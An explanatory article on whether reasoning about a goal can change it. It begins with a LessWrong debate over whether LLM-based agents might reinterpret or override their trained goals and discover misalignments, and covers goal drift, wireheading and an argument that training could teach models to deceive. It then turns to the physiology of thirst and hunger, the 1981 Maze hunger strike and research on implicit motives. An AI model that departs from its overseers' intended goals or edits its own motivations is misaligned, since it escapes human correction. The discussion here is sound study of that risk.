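# Thinking about a goal and changing it: can stated goals override built-in ones?

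## What is the difference between thinking about a goal and changing it?

A goal is an outcome that a person, an animal or a machine acts to bring about. Most goals serve other goals. For example, someone might save money to buy a house, and buy the house to live near family. A goal pursued for its own sake is a top-level goal, which philosophers usually call a final goal or a final end. People can put many of their goals into words, argue about them and drop them. They also act on motives they never chose, such as thirst, and on preferences they have never noticed. Computer programs that reason in ordinary language now have a similar mixture of goals stated in their instructions and tendencies from training that nobody wrote down. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked whether reasoning can correct false beliefs about such unstated motives, override them in action,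 or remove them.

The question took this form in 2025, in an exchange on the web forum LessWrong. Seth Herd had published a post there, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind chatbots, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Herd argued that an LLM-based AGI would sooner or later examine its own top-level goals, and that its conclusions would be very hard to predict.

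A commenter asked him to distinguish reasoning about top-level goals from changing them as a result. The commenter's example was thirst. People can work out why they get thirsty, and can even question whether they want thirst as a top-level goal, but they cannot decide not to have it. The commenter added that other goals have overridden thirst in a handful of people, but those people still felt thirsty.

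Herd answered that people and language-model agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) act partly on goals they state and partly on goals implicit in their nature, meaning their way of making decisions and the preferences that their neurons or networks encode. He granted that the implicit goals prevail, but only in a very broad sense. In the meantime, a system can adopt a stated goal that conflicts with them and act on it, as hunger strikers do. He also revised the post, replacing "changing" goals with "re-interpreting" them in many places but keeping "changing" in some prominent ones. He thought a model could be so wrong about its top-level goal that correcting the mistake would give it an entirely different idea of what it was pursuing, and that it might be fair to call this a change.

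Part of the trouble is that Herd uses "top-level goal" in two senses, which he gives in a footnote. He mainly means whatever the system decides to think of as its top-level goals, and secondarily what is true of the system's goals given the way its mind works. In the first sense, a system that changes its mind about its top-level goal has changed the goal. In the second, which the thirst example depends on, a change of mind may not change the goal. Herd kept the term loose on purpose because he saw little use in precisely defining something people were still discussing. That is reasonable in a forum post, but it means two people can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether a goal changed.

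### Stated and built-in goals

A stated goal is one that a system represents explicitly, so that it can report the goal and reason about it. Some philosophers hold that thinking runs in an inner language, and that to want something is to have a sentence for it in one's "desire-box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the box is a metaphor for the sentence's job, which is to combine with beliefs to produce further sentences or commands to act. Some computer systems literally store their goals as sentences. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals in ordinary language that a person can read.

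A built-in goal is one that shows in how a system makes decisions, whether or not the system represents it. Thirst is built in, and a thirsty person can usually report it too. The more puzzling cases are those where the system has nothing to report. A well-known example appears in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's review of Jerry Fodor's book on the inner-language theory. The designer of a chess program had told Dennett that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could then count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contained such a rule. Dennett used the case to argue against the idea that every belief or desire must have its own sentence somewhere inside the system.

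Chess programs combine a search function with an evaluation function, a design that *Learning to Play* (2026) traces to the early papers of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation scores each resulting position. Suppose the evaluation awards a point for every square that a player's pieces can reach. The queen reaches more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out early raises the score, even though the programmer wasn't thinking about queens when writing the rule.

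*On game psychology* (2009) includes a player's notes on a similar fault in another program. The player gave the program, which played Black, six free moves at the start. From that overdeveloped position, it typically attacked with its queen too soon. In one game, because of the early attack, it lost a knight on the 27th move to save its queen. The fault was typical of that unusual kind of position, so someone who had watched only ordinary games might not have suspected it.

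This quirk determines which of the available moves the program makes, and it persists even when it somewhat weakens the program's play. The program also contains no sentence about queens that anyone could argue with. These are the features that matter for what reasoning can do, even though the quirk may hardly deserve to be called a goal.

### Three meanings of "changing a goal"

Suppose a firm installs an assistant program to order its office supplies, and the manager tells it to save money. Its developers trained it on the purchase records of companies that were always in a hurry, so it prefers fast suppliers, though nobody intended that. Supplier A charges £480 for a batch of paper and delivers in two days. Supplier B charges £400 and delivers in nine. The assistant orders from A. Its choices fit a rule that adds £15 to the price for each day of waiting, which puts A at 480 + (2 × 15)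 = £510 and B at 400 + (9 × 15) = £535. The £15 figure is an observer's summary of what the assistant does, like the remark about the queen, and isn't written anywhere in the program.

*Reinterpretation* is a change in what a system believes its goal is or requires. The assistant looks through its past orders, finds that it has been paying extra for speed, and concludes that "save money" must have included the wages of staff who sit waiting for paper. It now describes its goal differently, but the £15 has not changed and it still orders from A. If it had concluded instead that the manager cared only about invoices, it would have had a reason to switch to B. A reinterpretation can therefore change a system's behaviour a great deal or give it an excuse to carry on as before.

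*Override* means acting against a built-in goal that still operates. After the manager complains and insists on the lowest invoice, the assistant writes out the prices before each order and buys from B. Its preference for speed still favours A, so the instruction has to outweigh that preference. For this batch of paper, the preference for A is worth £25, the gap between £535 and £510. If B took twenty days, the gap would be £190, and an instruction just strong enough to outweigh £25 might fail. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* argues that developers will need something like override. A system that writes personalised advertisements must stop to check its work against the law on honest advertising, and the check must be able to keep it from pursuing its top-level goal.

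*Structural change* is a change in the mechanism that produces the built-in goal, such as a brain circuit, program code or the numbers inside a neural network. The developers retrain the assistant on orders in which the cheapest supplier won, so it now counts a day of waiting as only £2. A's total is then £484 and B's is £418, so the assistant buys from B without any special instruction.

Override and structural change can't be told apart from the invoices alone, because B gets the order in both cases. If the manager's instruction is deleted, the orders drift back to A after an override but stay with B after retraining. The assistant's own reasoning was enough for the reinterpretation and contributed to the override, but the developers did the retraining. To cause a structural change itself, the assistant would have had to act on its conclusion by asking for the retraining or editing its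 own files.

In these terms, Herd and the commenter disagree less than they seemed to. The commenter denied that thinking about thirst produces structural change but accepted that a few people have overridden their thirst. Herd claimed that language-model agents could reinterpret and override their goals. They still disagree about how far a model could depart from its training in those two ways, and the commenter found it very hard to imagine a model reasoning its way out of following instructions.

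### Where changes in goals come from

Herd had worked on the problem before, in a 2018 book chapter with Read and two others on how an artificial agent's goals might shift after its designers had set them. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* starts from the motivation system, its term for whatever part of an agent judges how far a possible action or line of thought would advance the agent's goals. It describes two kinds. A goal maximiser has an explicit goal, which it must represent internally, and picks the action it predicts will best achieve that goal. A reward-driven system works more as mammals seem to. Part of the brain registers that a need has been met, as when a hungry animal gets food, and releases dopamine, which makes the actions that led there more likely next time. Such an animal pursues a mix of goals, implicit in the relative strengths of its different rewards.

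The chapter then names four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change. Two happen by accident as the agent learns, and two are deliberate. The chapter calls the deliberate ones "wireheading", after a science-fiction story about people who stimulate their own pleasure centres with electricity. The last column of the table below matches each way to the nearest of the three meanings of change, which are not the chapter's own terms.

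| Source of change | How it comes about | Example | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning gives value to new things | A person learns to like mushrooms | Structural change, by accident |
| Representation drift | Learning alters the concepts in which the agent understands its goal | Someone decides that "pets" should include cows | Reinterpretation, by accident |
| Motivation hacking | The agent edits its own motivation system | A person accepts an implant that gives constant ecstasy | Structural change, on purpose |
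| Representation hacking | The agent alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after live ones | Reinterpretation, on purpose |

Representation hacking fits its label only roughly, since the agent forms a false belief about whether it has met its goal, but its idea of the goal may stay the same. The table has no row for override because the chapter does not count it as a change of goal when one motive outweighs another, which happens many times a day in a reward-driven system.

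Motivation drift happens because whatever reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding in its own right, which is how people learn to want money. A designer who fears this can hard-code the agent's goals, but Herd and colleagues argue that doing so makes representation drift more dangerous. Suppose an agent is ordered to make as many diamonds as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Once it learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, the definition may no longer pick out what the designer had in mind. The danger is worse with a goal like "human happiness". An agent that began by pleasing people in ordinary ways might decide, as its understanding grew, that forcing heroin on them served the goal better.

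People seem to escape the worst of this because their motives are loose enough to drift. The chapter borrows the example of a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it, then loses the faith and goes on helping. Over the years, helping has acquired a value of its own, and the person finds a new justification for it. This is a hypothesis, and the chapter offers no experiment to support it. If it is correct, a change of belief about the goal at the top of a chain can leave the lower goals in place.

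In the implant example, someone who judges the offer by present goals will refuse, because those goals would stop mattering to them and go unfulfilled, while someone who adds up all future reward will accept. Designers might therefore build agents that use their current goals to judge the predicted effects of every option on the world. Herd and colleagues were not entirely convinced, partly because full prediction takes far more computation than relying on learned hunches about what has worked before. People appear to predict outcomes in full for only some of their decisions. The chapter suggests a compromise in which the agent uses hunches to guide its thinking and full prediction to choose its actions, including any that would change its own motives.

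### How a language model gets its behaviour

The chapter came out before language-model agents were in use, and they fit neither kind of motivation system neatly. Such an agent can have an explicit goal in words, but it also has many tendencies that rewards have shaped. Both come from how developers make it.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text and compare each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly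 in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over vast numbers of tokens. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a close but inexact parallel with the theory that the brain adjusts its connections towards whatever would best have predicted the next sensation.

Pretraining produces a model that continues any kind of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning: the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Herd's post separates three aims in this later training. Developers want the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, to keep pursuing a user's goal through a long task, and to solve hard problems by reasoning. The AI company Anthropic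 uses a constitution, a written list of principles, for the first aim. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* describes how the model criticises its own draft answers against this list and revises them.

Training on examples and scores changes numbers in the network, and none of these steps writes a goal into it as a sentence. Observers infer the resulting tendencies, as they do with the £15 a day. This is one reason developers cannot simply look up whether they got the goals they wanted. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) examine how hard it would be to train very capable models towards goals that match human interests, and argue that present methods could teach such models to deceive.

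When someone uses a trained model, its stated goal usually comes from the prompt, which is the text the model is given, including any standing instructions. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. The model reads each token it writes before producing the next, so a conclusion in the chain of thought can influence everything after it. In this way, a model can reinterpret its instructions or set aside a habit for the length of a task. But the words in the prompt affect the model only because of its training, which made it likely to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

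A comment under *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment* describes a model's weights as frozen after training, so that the model learns only from the text in front of it. A model that reasons its way to a new view of its goals adds to that text but doesn't change its weights. The new view is lost when the conversation ends, unless the developers have given the model a memory or later train it on the transcript.

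## Can a person decide not to be thirsty or hungry?

The commenter gave thirst as an example of a goal that people can question but can't decide to drop. Whether that is right depends on how thirst arises and on where a decision could have an effect between its cause and drinking.

### How thirst arises

The body steadily loses water in urine, sweat and breath. Much of the salt stays behind, so the blood becomes more concentrated. Two small brain regions, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis, detect the change. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains that these regions lack the barrier that keeps many substances in the blood away from most brain cells. Their cells can therefore respond directly to changes in the blood.

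Part of the sensor in the subfornical organ is a pore in the cell membrane called TMEM63B. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the pore opens and the cell fires faster. In a 2024 study, *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons*, mice without the pore in these cells drank less than normal when their blood was concentrated, and putting the pore back restored their drinking. The cells without it still responded to angiotensin II, a hormone that also promotes thirst.

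Signals from the two regions then travel to the insular and cingulate cortex. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) links these areas to the feeling of thirst. Other signals go to deeper regions, which release a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Thirst is unpleasant, and the wish to end it drives drinking. According to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, the brain cells involved become more active as the feeling becomes more unpleasant. Signals from the mouth help quench thirst, so relief comes soon after a drink.

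Researchers can produce the whole sequence without any shortage of water. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, they used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into thirst cells in the subfornical organ of mice, then switched the cells on with light. The mice licked a water spout an average of 508 times, compared with 3 for control mice. When the light was on for an hour but went off before the water arrived, the mice drank no more than usual. This kind of thirst seems to last only while the cells are firing.

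A decision enters this loop near the end, where it can determine whether someone walks to the tap or swallows. It can also change the causes of thirst, as when a person avoids salty food or takes a drink. But nothing in the loop connects the thought "I would rather not be thirsty" to the salt in the blood or the cells that detect it. The mouse experiments don't show whether attention or belief can dull the feeling in people, because researchers can't ask a mouse to commit to a cause.

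### How hunger arises

Hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These cells are called AgRP neurons, after a substance they release. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* describes how hormones control them. Ghrelin, which comes mainly from the stomach, makes them more active, while insulin and leptin, which comes from fat tissue, make them less active. When an animal hasn't eaten, ghrelin rises and the other two hormones fall, so the neurons become more active.

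The same paper reports that when researchers use light to switch on the cells in mice that have eaten all they want, the mice carry out a sequence of actions that earned them food when they were hungry. So the cells can set off a learned plan for getting food as well as the act of eating. Silencing the cells has the opposite effect. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice stop eating and starve to death when researchers destroy their AgRP neurons. Destroying them in newborn mice has little effect on feeding, perhaps because the young brain can still develop other ways to control it.

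Hunger also differs from thirst in its timing. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains that the activity of AgRP neurons drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. The mouse still eats because the earlier activity leaves a longer-lasting signal. Researchers disagree about how AgRP activity motivates eating. According to *Obesity*, a review of the biology of weight, one group found the activity highly rewarding when food was available, and another found it unpleasant when there was none. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on whether food is available.

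As with thirst, a person can choose how to respond to hunger and can change its causes by eating. Refusing to eat for long enough also changes them, which matters a great deal in a hunger strike.

### How long a decision can hold out

The urge to breathe is harder to resist than thirst or hunger. Most untrained adults can hold their breath for only about a minute before the urge becomes irresistible. They normally take a breath while still conscious, and those who do faint start breathing again on their own. Low oxygen and high carbon dioxide contribute to the urge but don't account for all of it. In an experiment published in 1954, the American physiologist Ward Fowler had volunteers hold their breath as long as they could, then take a few breaths of a gas mixture that didn't improve their oxygen or carbon dioxide levels. They still felt relief and could hold their breath again. The movement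 of breathing evidently eases the urge, much as wetting the mouth eases thirst.

People can refuse fluids for much longer, but medical estimates vary. Gétaz, Rieder and colleagues (2012), in *Hunger strike among detainees*, put survival without food or fluid at no more than a few days. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction*, a 2026 review, gives roughly 7 to 10 days without water. Wei and Brendel (2010), in *Psychiatry and Hunger Strikes*, write that death is a risk as early as 7 to 14 days. Heat, exertion and a person's starting condition probably explain some of the variation.

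For someone who drinks but doesn't eat, Wei and Brendel put the risk of death at six to eight weeks if the person was well nourished at the start. Gétaz and colleagues write that people of normal weight can survive up to two or two and a half months, with serious complications mostly from the fortieth day. The range in the 2026 review is 40 to 80 days, with irreversible damage possible after 15 to 30.

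| What the person refuses | How long refusal can last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Air | About a minute for most untrained adults | A breath the person can no longer prevent |
| Food and fluid | From a few days to about two weeks | A decision to drink, medical treatment or death |
| Food only | Roughly six weeks to two and a half months | A decision to eat, medical treatment or death |

The brain can move the breathing muscles even when a person has decided not to breathe, but it has no comparable reflex that picks up a glass or chews bread. Thirst and hunger have to work by making the person want to drink or eat. Other reasons can outweigh that desire, so a person can keep refusing food or water until they die.

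People can resist thirst for longer than they can resist the need to breathe, and some refuse fluids until they die. *Should Terminal Sedation Be Expanded to Individuals Who Choose to Die* discusses patients who stop eating and drinking to die, apart from sips to moisten the mouth or take medicine. The paper considers whether doctors should offer them deep sedation, which suggests that the symptoms can be hard to bear.

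Nearly all hunger strikers still take liquids, as the commenter believed. The commenter's explanation was that thirst becomes so horrible and hard to resist. Gétaz and colleagues, who also describe strikes without fluids as rare, give a different reason, which is that the striker would die before there was time to negotiate. Reyes (1998), in *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody*, describes the same reasoning from his work as a Red Cross doctor. When a few prisoners told him they planned a "dry" strike, he persuaded all of them to keep drinking by explaining that a strike has to last some time to attract attention and that early kidney failure would defeat its purpose.

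Strikers who drink may also need reminding to do so. Gétaz and colleagues advise doctors to tell them regularly to drink 1.5 to 2 litres a day, because thirst weakens during a fast. Peel (1997), in *Hunger strikes*, warns of dehydration because strikers may stop feeling thirst and hunger. These observations come from people who were taking fluids, so they don't show that thirst would be mild on a dry strike. The few prisoners who threatened one might have found it unbearable.

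### Why hunger fades during a long fast

Thomas Mahany, an American stonemason and veterans' campaigner, fasted for 29 days in 1970 to protest against the US incursion into Cambodia. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *The science of hunger strikes* (2013) that he was very hungry for three days and grew weaker, but woke up on the sixth day with plenty of energy. The information form that Gétaz and colleagues recommend for hunger strikers similarly describes hunger at first, followed by loss of appetite.

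*Long-Term Fasting-Induced Ketosis in 1610 Subjects* suggests that ketosis, a state in which ketones build up in the blood, could explain why people feel less hungry as a fast goes on. In a group of 32 patients it describes, ketones rose steadily from around the second day of a 12-day fast. The liver makes ketones from fat, but they become the body's main source of energy only later. According to Peel, the body draws on glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the liver and muscles, for the first few days. It then breaks down some of its protein, including muscle, to make sugar. By about the second week, it gets most of its energy from ketones and only about a tenth from protein.

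That is still a hypothesis, and one problem is that fasting lowers leptin and activates AgRP neurons, so on the hormone account alone, hunger should grow. Something must offset those signals in a long human fast, and ketones are a plausible candidate.

There is better evidence that conviction isn't what makes hunger fade. The patients in the ketosis research were fasting for their health, not for a political cause, yet hunger tends to fade for people like them too. A little food can also keep hunger going in someone who is fully committed to fasting. The paper on terminal sedation reports that hunger persists in patients who keep taking small feeds. Peel draws a similar contrast between total fasting and long-term severe undernourishment, in which people may drink to relieve their hunger. If resolve removed hunger, small amounts of food shouldn't make so much difference.

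A hunger striker's reasoning can make hunger fade, but only by leading them to fast. The striker decides not to eat, the body switches to a different fuel, and the hunger weakens whether or not the striker still believes in the cause. Deciding to fall asleep by taking a sleeping pill is indirect in the same way.

### The hunger strike of 1981

The best-known modern hunger strike took place in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland. The prisoners belonged to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and a smaller republican group, and they wanted the British government to treat them as political prisoners. Martin Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981* traces the dispute to 1 March 1976, when the government announced the end of special status for people convicted of terrorist offences.

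Statista's *The Troubles* lists the prisoners' five demands. They wanted the right to wear their own clothes, to refuse prison work and to associate freely with one another. They also wanted one visit, one letter and one parcel a week, and to get back the time off their sentences that they had lost by protesting. A first strike in 1980 ended after 53 days without a death because the strikers believed the government was about to make concessions. When it became clear that the demands would not be met, the prisoners planned another.

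Bobby Sands, an IRA member, stopped eating on 1 March 1981, and others joined the hunger strike at intervals. The prisoners had thought carefully about this timing. According to the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2021), they reasoned that two or three men dying at once would put no more pressure on the government than one death.

The hunger strikers refused all food. Accounts of the strike generally mention water and salt, and the men must have drunk, since nobody survives for two months without fluid. Ten of them died. Martin Hurson's fast was the shortest, at 46 days. Melaugh's list of the dead gives 59 days for Francis Hughes, 61 for Raymond McCreesh and 66 for Sands. The Irish Times' *Timeline of 1981 hunger strike* gives 62 days for Thomas McElwee, 71 for Kevin Lynch and 73 for Kieran Doherty. Peel's editorial puts the deaths at 45 to 61 days, so its upper figure is 12 days too low.

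A weekly official bulletin in PRONI's *Protests and Second Hunger Strike* (1981) records Sands's weight loss. By 16 April, in the seventh week of his fast, he had gone from about 64 kg to 49 kg. That was a loss of nearly a quarter, more than the roughly 18 per cent at which Peel says major medical problems begin, yet he lived for almost three more weeks.

Thirteen other men took part and survived, according to Integritas Healthcare. Some survived because relatives intervened. Reyes explains that the prison doctors respected a striker's refusal of food while he was fit to decide, but once he could no longer express a refusal, his family could ask for treatment. Paddy Quinn's parents did so on 31 July. Other strikers had warned their families that they would never forgive such a request.

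### Does starvation alter the decision?

Daniel Fessler, an evolutionary anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has questioned whether a hunger striker late in a fast is still acting on the original decision. He links severe weight loss to a fall in serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and argues that this fall makes people more aggressive and more willing to take risks. These changes could have helped our starving ancestors compete for food, but they could make a hunger striker more determined not to eat.

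His main human evidence is an experiment at the University of Minnesota near the end of the Second World War. About three dozen conscientious objectors lived on roughly 1,500 calories a day for six months and lost a quarter of their weight. Fessler told the Los Angeles Times that these pacifists began to have violent fantasies and to injure themselves; one chopped off some of his fingers.

In a 2003 paper on the treatment of hunger strikers, Fessler distinguished two effects of starvation. It can impair a person's ability to make decisions, in which case he advised doctors to follow instructions the striker gave early in the fast. He was more troubled that it might make strikers more impulsive and aggressive, and so more likely to starve to death, while they remained legally competent.

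Some writers have used his work to defend force-feeding, arguing that a prisoner's refusal deserves respect at first but loses its authority as starvation damages the mind. Lederman and Voo (2021), in *The Minnesota Starvation Experiment and Force Feeding of Prisoners*, reply that the experiment was unethical and had serious scientific shortcomings, and they question whether anyone should still cite it, or Fessler's paper, for this purpose. The scientific objection carries more weight here, because an unethical experiment can still produce true findings. Another problem is that the Minnesota volunteers ate too little for half a year, whereas hunger strikers usually eat nothing for weeks. Peel's contrast between the two states suggests that they may affect the mind differently too.

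There is little evidence from hunger strikers themselves. Mahany said he was "too tired to get angry", but his longest reported fast was 29 days. Peel cites a study in which a psychiatrist found that 77 per cent of 33 South African political prisoners were clinically depressed when admitted to hospital. They also had symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress, so detention may have harmed them as much as hunger did.

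The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) handles the problem by giving weight to the earlier decision. Doctors should first check that a striker is competent and understands the risks, then ask every day whether the striker wants to continue. If the striker later loses competence, an informed and voluntary refusal of feeding normally still holds. The declaration rules out forced feeding altogether and allows doctors to override an advance refusal only rarely, for instance when they think the striker made it under duress. If the striker then regains competence and still wants to fast, doctors should respect that decision.

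Fessler and the association therefore agree on the value of early instructions. The declaration doesn't settle his harder case, in which a striker remains competent but hunger has changed the striker's inclinations. Asking the striker every day would only record the altered choice. For the same reason, a refusal to eat on the first day is better evidence of the effect of reasoning than a refusal on the fiftieth.

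### Three readings of the strikers

Herd reads hunger strikes as cases in which people reasoned about their goals, decided that their top-level goals were something else, and proved the new goals dominant over the drives they started with by suffering and dying for them. The first entry of *The Diary of Bobby Sands* supports the part about reasoning. In it, Sands wrote that he had "considered all the arguments" and tried every other means. His conduct over the next 66 days shows that his stated goal controlled what he did.

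But there is little sign that the strikers stopped wanting to live. Reyes distinguishes them from people who attempt suicide because a political striker wants to live better, and accepts the risk of death as a soldier does when charging a strong position. He also describes a prisoner in the Caucasus whom doctors fed against his will once he was too weak to resist. The man protested vehemently, then quietly admitted that he was happy to be alive. He seems to have overridden his wish to live without losing it.

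Herd's reading also overstates how long the men had to resist hunger, if hunger faded in the Maze as it does in other long fasts. They would have faced it at full strength mainly in the first days. In the later weeks, the difficulty would have been accepting weakness, the loss of sight and hearing, and the approach of death, rather than resisting hunger.

The commenter's reading is that the striker overrode the drive but still felt it. This describes the early part of a strike well. In extracts that the journalist David Beresford selected for the Guardian, Sands thinks about heaven in his first week and is struck by the "awful thought" that nobody eats there. The reading needs correcting for the later weeks, when both hunger and thirst may weaken. A modified version still holds, because the decision didn't remove the feeling and the machinery behind it could still respond to food.

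On a third reading, the winning goal got its strength from feelings the men had not chosen. Nobody chooses to feel loyalty or anger at injustice any more than they choose to be thirsty, and both feelings were common in the Maze. In his first entry, Sands blames the strike on the "stark inhumanity" that he and his comrades had endured. A statement on behalf of the prisoners, reproduced in the CAIN archive on the Northern Ireland conflict, presents the fast as proof of their selflessness and the justice of their cause. An Phoblacht reports that Sands believed his death could win the demands and save the other strikers. On this reading, the men used reasoning to work out how to serve motives they already had, and those motives were stronger than hunger. Philosophers disagree about whether all motivation works like this.

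The third reading is compatible with the commenter's, since hunger can persist while loyalty outweighs it. It also leaves an important role for reasoning. Before the strike, 425 prisoners had been protesting by other means, including refusing to wash. Anger and loyalty might have kept that protest going indefinitely, but switching to a fast to the death required an argument about what would persuade the government.

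Better evidence could separate the three. Researchers could test whether conviction weakens hunger by comparing political hunger strikers with people fasting for their health who take in the same fluids and have the same ketone levels. If the strikers felt less hungry, their beliefs would be having an effect that the change of fuel doesn't explain. If both groups felt equally hungry, the commenter would be right that the decision didn't change the drive.

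To separate Herd's reading from the third, we would need to change a striker's social situation but not the arguments. Reyes's private consultations came close to this. Some prisoners in Latin America, alone with an outside doctor, asked for a transfer to the sick-bay so that they could eat again without losing face. Their cause hadn't changed, so the group had probably been sustaining their fast. Wei and Brendel also mention peer pressure, but point out that a group can help its members test their view of reality. The Irish strikers refused outside medical mediation altogether. That might reflect stronger conviction, stronger loyalty or both, but because they declined the consultations, we can't use this test to find out which.

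Loyalty to the dead seems to explain why the 1981 strike continued better than the prospects of success do. To men calculating only how to win the five demands, each death without a settlement should have made the next fast look less worthwhile. But on 29 July, after six deaths, the strikers refused a suggestion from representatives of two republican parties to suspend the strike for three months so that prison reforms could be reviewed. According to the Irish Times, Liam McCloskey joined on 3 August, the day after Doherty died, and others followed, including Patrick Sheehan on 10 August and Jackie McMullan on 17 August. Some of them may still have thought that one more death would be enough.

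## How far do people's stated aims control what they do?

Bobby Sands kept to his stated aim until he died, supported by comrades and a public cause. People who announce that they will exercise more or drink less usually have less support and give up sooner. Psychologists have measured how well people's accounts of what they want match their actual motives, and how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions change.

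### Motives people report and motives in their stories

In the late 1940s, the American psychologist David McClelland and his student John Atkinson wanted to measure hunger without asking people how hungry they were. They showed people pictures that suggested food and had them write stories. Those who had fasted for 16 hours wrote about getting food and going without it, while those who had just eaten breakfast did not. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2010), in *Introduction*, a history of this research, trace McClelland's distrust of self-reports to his youth, when he noticed that the values people professed in church had little to do with how they behaved the rest of the week.

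The researchers soon turned from hunger to the need for achievement, and later to the needs for power and affiliation (close, friendly relationships). They aroused a motive in an experiment, noted which themes appeared in people's stories as a result, then looked for those themes in stories that other people wrote under neutral conditions. They assumed that anyone who used many of these themes without prompting had a consistently strong motive.

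*Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments* describes a recent version of the test. Participants see six pictures, including ones of a boxer, a ship's captain and a couple by a river. They look at each picture for 10 seconds, then have four minutes to write a story about it. A trained scorer follows a manual to mark every instance of achievement, power or affiliation imagery in the stories. Questionnaires are simpler, since people rate how well statements about ambition or friendship describe them and the researcher adds up the ratings.

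In 1989, McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* that the two tests measure different kinds of motive. Questionnaires measure self-attributed motives, which people consciously ascribe to themselves. The stories are meant to reveal implicit motives, which are lasting needs that operate without the person's awareness. Someone with a strong implicit need for achievement enjoys mastering difficult tasks, whether or not they call themselves ambitious. Self-attributed motives are therefore close to stated goals, and implicit motives are built-in goals that people have trouble reporting.

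An experiment from 1955 had already suggested that each kind of motive affects different behaviour. Participants solved anagrams and judged another person's character. Of the two tasks, their story scores predicted only how well they did on the anagrams, while how much they said they valued achievement predicted only which traits they saw in the other person.

The 1989 paper generalised this. Implicit motives respond to the pleasure of an activity and show in what people do when nobody tells them what to do, while self-attributed motives respond to social expectations and show in how people meet a specific demand. For example, a student who says she values achievement might choose the harder course when her tutor asks, then spend most of her free time with friends. Schultheiss and Brunstein report that a 1992 meta-analysis (a study pooling the results of many others) supported both predictions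 for achievement.

For a time, McClelland denied that questionnaires measured motives at all. Thrash and Elliot (2002) accept both self-attributed motives, measured by questionnaire, and implicit motives, measured from stories, because both energise and direct behaviour. But the goals people set themselves seem to come mainly from their self-attributed motives. In *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, people's personal goals matched their questionnaire scores but showed no positive link with the corresponding story scores. People with a stronger implicit need for power even tended to report weaker power goals.

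### Could the picture test be measuring nothing?

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined results from 56 samples and 6,151 people. The average correlation between the two kinds of measure was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of that correlation is the share of variation they have in common, 1.7 per cent. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, though the figure for power was not clearly different from zero. The 1992 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.09 for achievement.

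McClelland's theory predicts a correlation near zero, but the same result would appear if the stories measured nothing. Critics have long pointed out that the stories one person writes agree poorly with each other. Someone may write a lot about achievement in a story about the boxer but not mention it in the one about the ship's captain. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, is high when people who score high on one part of a test also tend to score high on the others. It is typically low for picture stories.

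Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, reply that researchers have misused the index by treating each picture as a test item. They instead added up the scores for each category of image across all the pictures and treated the categories as items, which generally gave higher values. This shows that the category scores are consistent with each other, although the stories still vary from picture to picture.

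*A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* models that variation using theories in which motives rise and fall over time. On these theories, someone who has just written about winning may have satisfied the need for achievement for the moment, so their next story would contain little about it. That drop would be part of how the motive normally works, not a sign that the person lacks it.

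People's scores are also somewhat stable. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* finds that scores on alternative measures of implicit motives correlate at 0.41 to 0.85 when people are retested after two weeks to two years, and that picture-story scores are about as stable. A test with stable scores that also predict how people do on anagrams must be measuring something, but it can still be too imprecise to show what a particular person really wants.

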